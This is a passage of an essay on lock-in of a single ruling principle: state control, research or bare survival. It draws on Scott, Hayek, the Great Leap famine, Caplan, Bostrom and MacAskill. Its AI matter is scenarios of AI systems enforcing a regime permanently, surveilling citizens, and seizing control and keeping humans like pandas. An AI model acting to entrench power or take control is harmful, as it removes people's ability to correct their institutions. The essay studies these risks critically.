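- Civil society, meaning the groups and associations outside the state, is too weak to resist. War, revolution or economic collapse has often weakened it.

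Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) recounts Scott's discussion of the architect Le Corbusier, who despised the disorder of Paris. Le Corbusier had a strong high-modernist faith in rational planning, but his plan to demolish a large part of central Paris and replace it with rows of towers was never carried out, because nobody with the power to impose it wanted to.

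Tanzania in the 1970s had all four conditions. Most rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads, where the government found it hard to reach them. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to move to villages with schools, clinics and clean water, and to farm partly in common. He first hoped they would move voluntarily, but too few did, so in 1973 he made the move compulsory. By 1976 officials had moved at least five million people, sometimes burning their old houses to stop them going back.

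Planners preferred sites near roads, with houses in straight rows. Scott reports that about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming, so people had to walk long distances to usable fields. The farmers had known which patches stayed damp in a dry year, and many had spread their risk by mixing crops and scattering their plots. Much of this knowledge was about particular pieces of land, so it lost most of its usefulness when the farmers moved.

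Tanzania had to import large quantities of food from 1973 to 1975. Drought was partly responsible, so it is hard to say how much Nyerere's villagisation programme contributed. The programme did bring schools and clinics closer to many people. Nyerere was a fairly mild ruler who wanted his people to live better, and his officials chose such poor land because they judged sites by what they could see on a map, not out of cruelty.

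### Knowledge that no ministry holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek had already explained this kind of failure in general terms in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine nobody is using. No single person has all of it, and much of it is out of date by the time it reaches a ministry. Statistics can't capture it, because compiling them means treating different things as the same.

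Hayek's solution was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he also argued that anyone who plans a whole economy needs a single ranking of everything people want. People have never agreed on such a ranking, so the planner has to impose one. On this view, a government that aims to control only the means of production also ends up deciding which goals people should pursue.

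The introduction to *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* says that Scott provided convincing evidence for Hayek's case against central planning, even though he tried to distance himself from Hayek. Scott kept his distance because he thought that large markets also simplify the world and destroy local ways of doing things.

Hayek's argument is much stronger against running farms from the capital than against stopping somebody from building a bomb, because a police force doesn't need to know everything about a society to prevent one kind of act. Prices also wouldn't help against most of Bostrom's vulnerabilities, and one type, 2b, arises because people respond to private incentives.

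Better technology would only partly solve the knowledge problem. A state with cameras on everyone could learn far more about soils and idle machines than Nyerere's officials did. But it would see only what people did, and much knowledge exists only because somebody was free to try something. A controlling state that understood this would permit some experiments, but only while they were useful and caused no trouble.

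### Grain that existed only on paper

Information gets even worse when the people who supply it are afraid. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and reach communism within a few years. The Communist Party merged farms into huge communes and demanded record harvests, and local officials competed to report them. One commune in Hubei province claimed more than 270 tonnes of rice per hectare, about a hundred times an ordinary yield. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly double that of 1957. It reduced the figure to 250 million the next year, and Chinese statisticians later put the true harvest at about 200 million.

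The state used these reports, in part, to decide how much grain to take. The table gives official figures, in millions of tonnes, that China published much later.

| Year | Harvest | Taken by the state | Share taken | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 195 | 48 | 25% | 147 |
| 1958 | 200 | 59 | 29% | 141 |
| 1959 | 170 | 67 | 40% | 103 |
| 1960 | 144 | 51 | 35% | 93 |

The harvest fell by 13% between 1957 and 1959, but the state took 40% more grain. It sold some of this back to villages, so villagers had more to eat than the last column shows. It also exported about 4 million tonnes in 1959. Planners who believed in the surplus had cut the area sown with grain by about 9% that year.

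This was Goodhart's law in its adversarial form, since officials' careers depended on the numbers they reported. The economist Bryan Caplan gives another reason in *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Under a totalitarian government, warning of a coming disaster is close to dissent, which is close to disloyalty. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views. After that, honest reports were even more dangerous.

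The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that rural China as a whole kept enough food to have avoided a severe famine if it had been shared more equally. They also found that during the famine, death rates were higher in places that produced more grain per person, which was not true in normal years. Their explanation is that the state set its grain demands in advance, took a larger share from productive areas and could not adjust when a local harvest failed. So the famine would probably have been serious even if officials had been more honest.

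Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to at least 45 million. The lowest are based on official death rates, with little or no adjustment. The demographer Peng Xizhe estimated 23 million, the journalist Yang Jisheng 36 million and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. Caplan uses the journalist Jasper Becker's figure of 30 million. Researchers disagree about how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died anyway.

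Mao wanted grain, steel and communism, and he used state control to get them. His policies failed badly at producing grain, but the state stayed in control. Caplan observes that Communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death. A government that cared only about order would therefore have had less reason than Mao to regret the famine, provided that hungry people stayed quiet.

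### Bad states and weak states

*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that Scott blames legibility when he should blame the authoritarian state. It compares his four conditions to the claim that the worst wildfires need dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist, where the arsonist stands for the authoritarian state. On this view, legibility is harmless without such a state and often useful, since a government can't vaccinate children it doesn't know about.

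Scott largely accepts the point about legibility. He describes a map that officials in occupied Amsterdam made in 1941, on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The map helped the Nazis deport the city's Jews, but he notes that a different government could have used the same information to feed them.

Weak states also produce disasters. After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, war and famine killed more than 200,000 people by most estimates. India has had no famine on China's scale since independence, which the economist Amartya Sen attributed to elections and a free press. Yet he and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused in total. China had built a better basic health care system, so its people lived longer.

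These replies show that a society should want a capable state, but not that it should want as much state control as possible. Drèze and Sen also point to Kerala, an Indian state that achieved low death rates under elected governments without a famine. Kerala had the clinics and schools, and it also had newspapers and opposition parties that could complain when something went wrong.

The arsonist comparison strengthens the case against making control the only aim. Scott treats an authoritarian state and a weak civil society as conditions that may or may not be present. A government that maximised control would create both, because independent courts, unions and newspapers limit what it can do. It would therefore remove the protections that, under other governments, stop bad plans from becoming disasters.

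### Why total control has tended to soften

Totalitarian governments have killed enormous numbers of people, but the worst of them have not lasted long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to be short-lived. He argues that they needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and that most of it was meant to change human nature by turning ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of the regime.

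That ambition depended on leaders who believed in it. *Governance by True Believers* (Congleton, 2020) analyses people with "supreme" duties, which they put above nearly everything else they value. Congleton agrees with earlier research that such beliefs motivated many of history's least attractive governments, but he also considers people who hold supreme duties without supporting totalitarian rule. A society can rank one aim far above the others and still tolerate people who disagree.

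Caplan gives three main reasons why totalitarian regimes fell or softened:

- **Outside rivals.** Nazi Germany faced no serious opposition at home after Hitler became dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis.
- **Succession.** Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors were less extreme. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands.
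- **Loss of belief.** Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system.

Caplan thinks the Soviet and Chinese systems could have continued. He argues that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began, and that the new leaders were simply unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve the systems.

A regime can try to protect its officials' beliefs by cutting itself off from other countries, but it then stops learning from them, falls behind and may eventually become easy to conquer. It can escape this dilemma completely only in a world with no free countries, where either one totalitarian government rules everyone or a few equally stagnant totalitarian states have divided the planet, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

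North Korea fits this theory poorly. It has kept itself isolated under three generations of one family and has lasted longer than the Soviet Union. In Econlib's *The theory and practice of oligarchical collectivism book club commentary part 6*, Caplan suggests that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so conditions are unlikely to improve until the whole founding generation has died. A founder who trains his son may delay the improvement. Nuclear weapons have also made North Korea much harder to conquer than a country so poor would otherwise be.

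New technology could remove the other causes of collapse. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine had kept them in perfect health. Brain scans could identify secret sceptics before they rose through the party, and drugs could make people docile without making them much less productive. A government could also use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the party, or breed loyal citizens. Better surveillance of the public worries Caplan less, because the greatest danger to these regimes came from doubters near the top. *Maximizing long-term impact* lists more extreme possibilities, including dictators who use superintelligent servants or a virus that reprograms people's genes.

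Technology has also worked against state control. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc organise and learn about the outside world. The historical evidence is also thin. Caplan acknowledges that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was basically one case, because the regimes were so closely connected.

He nevertheless estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. The estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These figures are consistent only if he puts the chance of a single world government at 20% at most, since 25% of 20% is 5%.

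Bostrom counts strong global governance as part of the protection against black balls, while Caplan considers it the main political risk factor for permanent tyranny. In correspondence, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but that if it became totalitarian, nobody would have a free country to compare it with. Since he thinks an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, he would accept the risk of a world government only to avoid a very large and well-established danger. Caplan says his estimates are guesses, and they don't distinguish a world government with unlimited powers from one that could only inspect laboratories and enforce disarmament.

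### Two ways to keep people in order

Drugs and genetic engineering might also make total control much less violent. Caplan notes that people in such a society could simply want to do what their government asked. Two novels depict states with this aim, one ruling mainly by force and the other by pleasure.

In Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, written around 1920, the One State governs a walled city whose people have numbers for names. They live in glass apartments, follow a timetable and may lower their blinds only for approved sex. Secret police watch them, and their ruler, the Benefactor, executes offenders in public. When a revolt breaks out anyway, the state's doctors start using X-rays to destroy the part of the brain that produces imagination. The narrator, a mathematician, has the operation and afterwards watches calmly while torturers pump the air from around the woman he loved.

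The World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) has the motto "Community, Identity, Stability". It grows people in bottles for one of five castes, teaches them in their sleep to like their place in society, and gives them the pleasant drug soma, so hardly anyone wants to rebel. One of its rulers, Mustapha Mond, explains that stability required giving up great art, religion and most of science. He suppresses discoveries that a society devoted to knowledge would welcome. The rulers also keep labour-saving inventions out of use, because an experiment with shorter working hours caused unrest.

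Huxley's state keeps order better than Zamyatin's, since it has no revolution to put down. A hedonist would also much prefer it. A ruler who wanted only order would agree, but because soma controls people better than public executions do, and he would replace soma with brain surgery if that worked better still. Mond lets the few people who can't fit in live on remote islands, where they may think and write as they like. A ruler who cared only about stability would keep those islands just until he had a safer way of dealing with their inhabitants.

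*Our Posthuman Future*, by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, argues that cheap information technology helped to defeat the kind of regime Orwell feared, but that it remains to be seen whether Huxley was right. The rebels in Zamyatin's novel *We* are more hopeful. One of them asks the narrator to name the final number, and when he says there isn't one, she replies that there is no final revolution either. Her argument depends on there always being people who want another revolution, but by the end of the book surgeons are already removing citizens' imagination so that they won't want one.

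## How a ruling principle becomes permanent

China's leaders gave up the Great Leap Forward after about three years, and within a generation they had in effect returned farming to private hands. People had starved to death under the policy, but their grandchildren didn't have to live under it.

Suppose a civilisation lasts for a million years and adopts an aim that halves the value of every year spent pursuing it. If people drop the aim after 50 years, they lose the equivalent of 25 good years, or 0.0025% of what they could have had. If they never drop it, they lose the equivalent of 500,000 good years, which is 20,000 times as much, even though the aim is equally mistaken in both cases.

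### How an aim protects itself

A principle can become hard to remove without anybody planning it. The research civilisation might begin by promoting whoever produces the most findings, which seems reasonable because it wants findings. The new leaders decide what schools teach, and they replace history and music with more mathematics. A generation or two later, few adults have studied anything that would help them explain what the closed theatres were for. Complaining about the closures produces no findings, so colleagues take it as a sign of poor ability. The ministry collects figures only on research, so it has no record of anyone being lonely or bored. The leaders therefore see only favourable evidence and continue as before.

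Promotion alone can remove most doubters from the senior ranks of a government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of junior officials privately doubt the principle, and that believers are three times as likely as doubters to rise to each next rank. About 8% of officials promoted once would be doubters, and fewer than 1% of those promoted three times. But experience can produce new doubters. If 5% of the believers lose their faith at each rank, the share of doubters levels off at about 7.5%. A government that wants to be rid of them therefore has to control what its officials see as well as whom it promotes.

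The winning principle need not be a good one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which draws on the work of the political scientist Paul Pierson, notes that large technical systems often become locked in less because of merit than because of coordination, sunk costs, routines and even small chance events. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence people, people influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. Each slows change in the others, so a whole population can get stuck more firmly than any one person would. In the model, the problem is worse when a few people have most of the connections. The model uses simplified networks, and real societies may have more ways out.

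Rulers have often tried to speed the process up by force. The philosopher William MacAskill lists examples of purges in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In the Albigensian Crusade of 1209–1229, the Church's armies killed about 200,000 Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. These cases are good evidence that people with power try to entrench their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they succeed, since Mary's policy barely outlived her.

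### Removing what used to end regimes

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) whether a society could escape this pattern. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They count something as locked in once there is little reasonable doubt about how it will turn out in the long run. Rulers may still be able to change it, but they almost certainly won't.

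They identify four main reasons why governments have been unstable, and argue that technology or politics could remove each of them.

| What has brought change | Example | What could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A single world power |
| Ageing and death | Successors to Stalin and Mao were less extreme | Very long lives, or rulers that exist as software |
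| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A time when people have already made every major invention |
| Rebellion | An army launches a coup or lets one happen | Automated soldiers and officials |

A ruler would also have to keep the original aim intact. Written instructions leave out most of what their author thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as a computer emulation of a human brain or an AI system that has spent a long time learning exactly what its makers meant. Whenever a new kind of case came up, officials could start a fresh copy and ask for its judgement.

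Computers could preserve that mind almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of developing an error between checks, and the errors are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03%, and with nine copies it is about one in 80 million. Copies in the same building don't fail independently, because one earthquake could destroy them all, so an institution would spread them around the Earth and eventually to other star systems.

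Enforcement has been harder to preserve than ideas, because dictators have needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes change sides. MacAskill imagines a dominant power that puts an AI system in charge of enforcing a constitution and gives it control of the police robots. Officials could occasionally reload the original system to check whether later versions still agree with it. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

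Finnveden and colleagues also consider assigning a loyal AI to watch each person. At 2022 prices, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. That comes to almost $90,000 a year per person, which no government could have afforded for its whole population. They expect computing to become much cheaper and societies much richer, and they think a government could probably stay in power with far less surveillance.

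Long-lived rulers may be less of a danger than they seem. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Caplan, by contrast, attributes much of the softening of Soviet and Chinese communism to succession. Both could be right, since a few unusually secure dictators could die in office while most lose power in some other way. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. They would be dangerous mainly because they would replace the people who might have overthrown him.

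A regime could also outlast its ruler. If people could choose their children's preferences, or design the artificial beings who come after them, each generation could pass on its values unchanged. Most citizens would sincerely support their rulers, as in Huxley's World State, so MacAskill thinks such a dictatorship would hardly need surveillance. People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and others might do the same to prove their loyalty to a party.

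### One power with no outside

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Unlike most bad governments, a bad singleton would have no independent neighbours. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but a democratic world republic could be one too, as could a moral code that everybody accepted and enforced on each other.

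People under a bad singleton would have no freer country to compare with their own, which was Caplan's worry about a world government. Bostrom points out that they also couldn't emigrate or learn from foreign inventions, and that no neighbour could invade. Nothing obvious would then break the loop in the research civilisation. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be "perpetually stable".

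He also gives reasons to want a singleton. Separate powers may be unable to stop an arms race, or a race to settle space that burns up the resources everybody hoped to use. A good singleton could keep many different societies inside it, which would restore some of the missing comparisons. But a singleton that maximised one principle would keep that variety only while it served the principle.

Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that systems that force everyone to do the same thing are "terrifyingly dangerous". He accepts that a singleton might be useful, and perhaps even worth some loss of autonomy, if it stopped humanity from destroying itself. But he worries that we could lose most of the future even if its values were only subtly bad. He also suspects that there are kinds of value nobody has discovered yet. Pleasure and pain probably appeared long before any creature had a sense of justice, and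 he sees no reason why the process should stop with us. We might be like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest good. A civilisation with a fixed aim would have no reason to look for anything better.

### Dividing up the stars

Several powers could also become permanent side by side. If a group holding a star system can defend it even against a much stronger attacker, whoever gets each system first may keep it for as long as they like. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives several reasons why defenders might have this advantage. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets from light-years away, while defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

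The rule for sharing out the stars would then matter a great deal. "Finders keepers" favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction favours whoever is richest. MacAskill calculates that launching small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output, so the division could happen soon after people learned to build such craft. Long before then, SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, once its Starship rocket is in service. On a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether that lead could shut rivals out of space and how the rivals might fight back.

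If a civilisation that maximised order held a tenth of the stars for ever, the other nine tenths could still go well, so a divided universe is less frightening than a singleton in that respect. But people born in that tenth would be no better off than under a singleton unless they could leave.

### How long is permanent?

If a regime's yearly chance of overthrow, p, stays the same however old it is, then its chance of lasting t years is (1 − p)^t. The time by which half of such regimes have fallen is

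t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Half have fallen after | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | Practically none |
| One in a million | About 693,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in a billion | About 693 million years | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The Soviet Union existed for 69 years, which is typical of a regime in the top row. The risk of collapse may have been constant in the past, since Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that civilisations don't seem to become more likely to collapse as they get older. He infers that they fall through bad luck and that the best protection is to have backup civilisations elsewhere, but a tyranny could also protect itself this way.

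If a regime has even a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting ten million years is only about one in 22,000. *Until the stars burn out* uses this point to question how much weight people should give to very bad but unlikely kinds of lock-in. If the chance of escape limits how long the harm can last, a milder and more probable kind may be the greater worry.

The risk might not stay constant, though. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for only ten years but use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 5% chance of falling in its first ten years, and the same chance in the next 20, the next 40, and so on. About 42% of such governments would survive 17 of these periods, which cover more than a million years. If the risk had stayed at 5% per decade, half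 would have fallen within 135 years. If each period's risk were also half that of the one before (5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, and so on), about 90% of these governments would never fall.

I chose these percentages only to show the arithmetic, and a real regime could easily fail at the second step. But they show that a government doesn't need million-year technology on its first day.

### Could the aim still come loose?

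Values might drift even if computers stored them perfectly. An AI system has to keep learning to act competently, and if its values are mixed up with its beliefs and habits, as human values seem to be, learning could change them. The concepts that define its aim could also shift as it understood the world better. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could keep resetting its systems to a trusted state and have them supervise one another. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, tell each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agreed.

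If that failed, an institution could ban whatever line of thought was causing the trouble. It could stop all progress in philosophy, or in technology as well, and even an incoherent set of values might then last for millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of drift, and they are most confident about a society that stays on Earth and stagnates.

Of the three principles, state control looks the easiest to make permanent, because a civilisation devoted to it could ban philosophy and invention with little harm to its aim. A civilisation devoted to research couldn't, because its aim is to keep making discoveries, so its leaders would keep meeting ideas that might change their minds about research. One devoted to survival could stagnate for a long time, but it would eventually need the technology to leave Earth.

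Rivals could also displace a ruling principle. The economist Robin Hanson has described a settlement of space in which colonists vary and compete, and the most successful ones spread. No ruler's aim would be safe for long in such a universe. Finnveden and colleagues think a power that already dominated Earth could prevent this competition by stopping unauthorised launches and sending out its own loyal colonists first. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than ours when we meet them.

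So the outcome depends a good deal on whether one power takes control before large-scale settlement begins. In 2005, Bostrom thought that such a power, which he called a singleton, would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. That trend is real, but it is weak evidence that a singleton will form, because every earlier step left some groups outside and a singleton would leave none.

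It is also hard to write down an aim that will still make sense in a million years. "Maximise knowledge" doesn't specify whether the digits of π count as knowledge, and future cases will be much stranger. A stored mind could judge those cases as they arose. Its judgements might not match the founders', but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruler might still prefer one imperfect handover to an endless series of them. An aim can also be enforced after it has lost its original meaning, and people living under a bad reading of "knowledge" would be no better off because the founders had meant something else.

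### Do effects fade?

A more general objection is that almost everything people do now will eventually stop mattering. Empires and religions have come and gone, and a dictatorship that looks permanent today may matter little in 10,000 years. People who hold this view often make an exception for extinction because it is irreversible.

MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that change can end, so his case depends on the technologies described above.

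He also questions whether extinction is a special case. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. If both chances are a half, our extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, so anyone who wants to prevent it for the sake of the distant future must believe that one civilisation could be predictably better than another.

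The objection weakens advice about what to do now more than it weakens the claim that lock-in is a danger. We may have no idea whether a particular law or election today will make a bad lock-in more or less likely in 500 years. But if a regime arose with no rivals and with machines that reliably followed its orders, it could still last a very long time.

### How likely is it?

Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss what would be feasible, not what people will choose. They think it is more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They also point out that even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state adds up. At 0.1% a year, an unsettled world would have a 63% chance of entering one within 1,000 years. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls, but people who feared lock-in would try to lower it.

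MacAskill expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty in the future's value, measured as variance, and thinks most of that will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Assadi in 2026, says lock-in this century is reasonably likely and at least as likely as extinction. The two estimates aren't independent, since MacAskill contributed to both. They are also judgements, not calculations from past cases, and both rely heavily on AGI arriving soon and on somebody wanting to use it for lock-in. Neither covers how often a single principle would be locked in, and a compromise between several powers could also become permanent.

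### Entrenching tolerance

One possible safeguard against a bad aim becoming permanent is to make something better permanent first, such as free elections, basic rights and room for many ways of life. Finnveden and colleagues see some merit in this, and suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Some stability might even be necessary, because a society open to every change could be taken over by people who would prevent any further change.

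Waiting also makes some agreements harder to reach. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to insurance, which can benefit both sides only while nobody knows whose house lightning will strike. Rival groups that don't yet know which of them will become powerful might all agree to protect the losers. Once one of them had won, it would have much less reason to sign.

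A permanent guarantee of tolerance is also a form of lock-in. To stop every future majority from abolishing elections, its guardians would need loyal enforcers, protection from rivals and a fixed understanding of what counts as an election. An order-maximising government would also want loyal enforcers and protection from rivals. The founders could also get the details wrong. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of libertarians who permanently forbid interference with individual freedom. If somebody later invented a weapon that anyone could make at home, people might badly need to interfere with that freedom, and the guardians would stop them.

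The founders could allow later generations to amend the guarantee, perhaps after a long period of reflection. That would let people correct the founders' mistakes, but a majority that had come to care only about order could use the same procedure to abolish the guarantee.

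## Survival of the species as the only aim

A society's descendants may be able to correct its mistakes about science or government, but only if humanity survives. Other goods seem to need somebody alive to create or enjoy them, so people who disagree about whether pleasure, knowledge or beauty matters most can agree on keeping humanity going. People who don't know what matters most also have a reason to favour survival, because it gives later generations time to find out.

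In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could have a very long future.

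### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how large that future could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and humanity would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives for each second it delayed settling there. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second of delay.

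These numbers seem to call for settling space as fast as possible, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small part of the time available. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce the same value every year for a billion years. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of the total, as much as the expected loss from one extra percentage point of risk that humanity never settles it at all. For someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, Bostrom therefore reduces the whole of ethics to "Minimize existential risk!" (According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, people who use that phrase now usually mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion, not of delay.)

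Pluralists can accept most of this argument. Bostrom allows good lives to include relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty. He does assume that one person's good life counts for no less because many others exist, and that goods in the distant future count about as much as goods today. Someone who values variety, and thinks a huge population would eventually exhaust it, could still agree if some other large part of value kept growing with the population.

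People who care only about those who are alive now, or who will exist anyway, have less reason to make survival the only aim. On their view, extinction in 2003 would have been bad mainly because six billion people would each have lost about 40 years of life. Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it very important but not the only priority. He adds that some people alive today might live long enough to settle the stars if technology advanced quickly, which would give them a reason to want faster progress as well as safety.

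### Why maxipok is not a rule for bare survival

Bostrom had already proposed a rule of thumb along these lines in 2002. He called it maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". An OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe, which means either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he lists four kinds of existential catastrophe:

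- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which civilisation never comes near the technology it could have had;
- flawed realisation, in which it gets that technology but uses it in a way that is hopelessly and permanently bad;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets the technology and has good prospects, then ruins them for ever.

Humanity could survive three of these four catastrophes. In an example from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, a superintelligent AI takes control and creates a future with almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas. Someone following maxipok would try to prevent this, but a government that maximised bare survival might welcome it, since the AI could protect people from asteroids and plagues better than they could protect themselves.

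The survival civilisation described at the start, with its sealed colonies, rations and breeding programme, would probably also count as an existential catastrophe if it could never change. People who put survival above everything else therefore can't rely on Bostrom's rule, and need to argue that survival is worth having even when nearly everything that made it promising is gone.

### What has to survive

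People who make survival the only aim need to decide what survival means. Baum and colleagues count any civilisation that traces back to the present population as survival, but very different futures would qualify under other definitions.

| What must survive | A future that would pass | A future that would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human bodies | A few thousand people in an AI's wildlife park | Happy people who have all moved their minds into computers |
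| Human genes | Frozen embryos in a vault, with nobody alive to raise them | Descendants who have redesigned their DNA |
| Human culture | Machines that perform Beethoven but feel nothing | Healthy people who have forgotten everything before their own time |
| Conscious minds descended from ours | Billions of minds in constant pain | A museum that runs itself |

Survival of the species could mean that people keep their bodies, their memories or their culture. A policy that maximised only one of these would allow some futures that hardly anybody wants. Requiring all three helps, but it makes the aim much less simple. Requiring that the survivors also live well adds an aim other than survival.

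Forethought describes a rule called Max-PS, under which people should maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. This definition of survival is so loose that someone who followed the rule would have no reason to stop an AI system from killing every human and building its own civilisation. Humans would have created the AI, so its civilisation would still count as being of human origin.

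A definition of existential risk based on the whole species can also miss the destruction of a people. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for not building genocide into his philosophy. It argues that genocide fits his definition of an existential risk because those who commit it want to permanently replace some ways of being human with others. The fit is doubtful, since his definition requires a drastic loss of humanity's potential, and a people can vanish while most of that potential remains. But this supports the chapter's criticism, because an official who looked only at humanity's chance of survival would see no loss in a genocide that left the chance unchanged.

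### What a survival policy would permit

Suppose, as an invented example, that humanity has ten colonies, each with an independent 10% chance of dying out in the next thousand years. The chance that they all die out is one in ten billion. Now suppose that travel between the colonies creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disease that kills everybody. Banning travel would make extinction about ten million times less likely, so a survival maximiser would ban it, even if families in different colonies could never meet again.

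An eleventh colony would reduce the risk of extinction from one in ten billion to one in a hundred billion. Most planners would have stopped long before this, but no risk is small enough for a maximiser to ignore. If too few people volunteered to live on a frozen moon, the government would send them. Inbreeding or a few bad years can wipe out a small colony, so officials would also decide who had children, how many and with whom. Surveillance would become permanent and would cover anything that might slightly raise the risk, whereas Bostrom's argument for policing dangerous inventions covers only acts that could devastate civilisation.

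A sensible survival policy would preserve some variety. Colonies with the same crops, machines and laws could all fail for the same reason, so the government might give each a different constitution. One colony might be a pleasant democracy. But its people couldn't vote to open their port, and people who hated the colony they were born in couldn't move to a better one.

A survival maximiser might also stop nearly all research for a very long time to avoid creating new dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation that faced only natural dangers would last about a million years on average. Ord puts the total risk for the next hundred years at one in six, mostly because of technology. The maximiser would still need a way to deflect asteroids and, eventually, spacecraft to escape the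 warming Sun, so it would permit the few inventions that reduced risk and try to prevent the rest.

### Multiplying survival by flourishing

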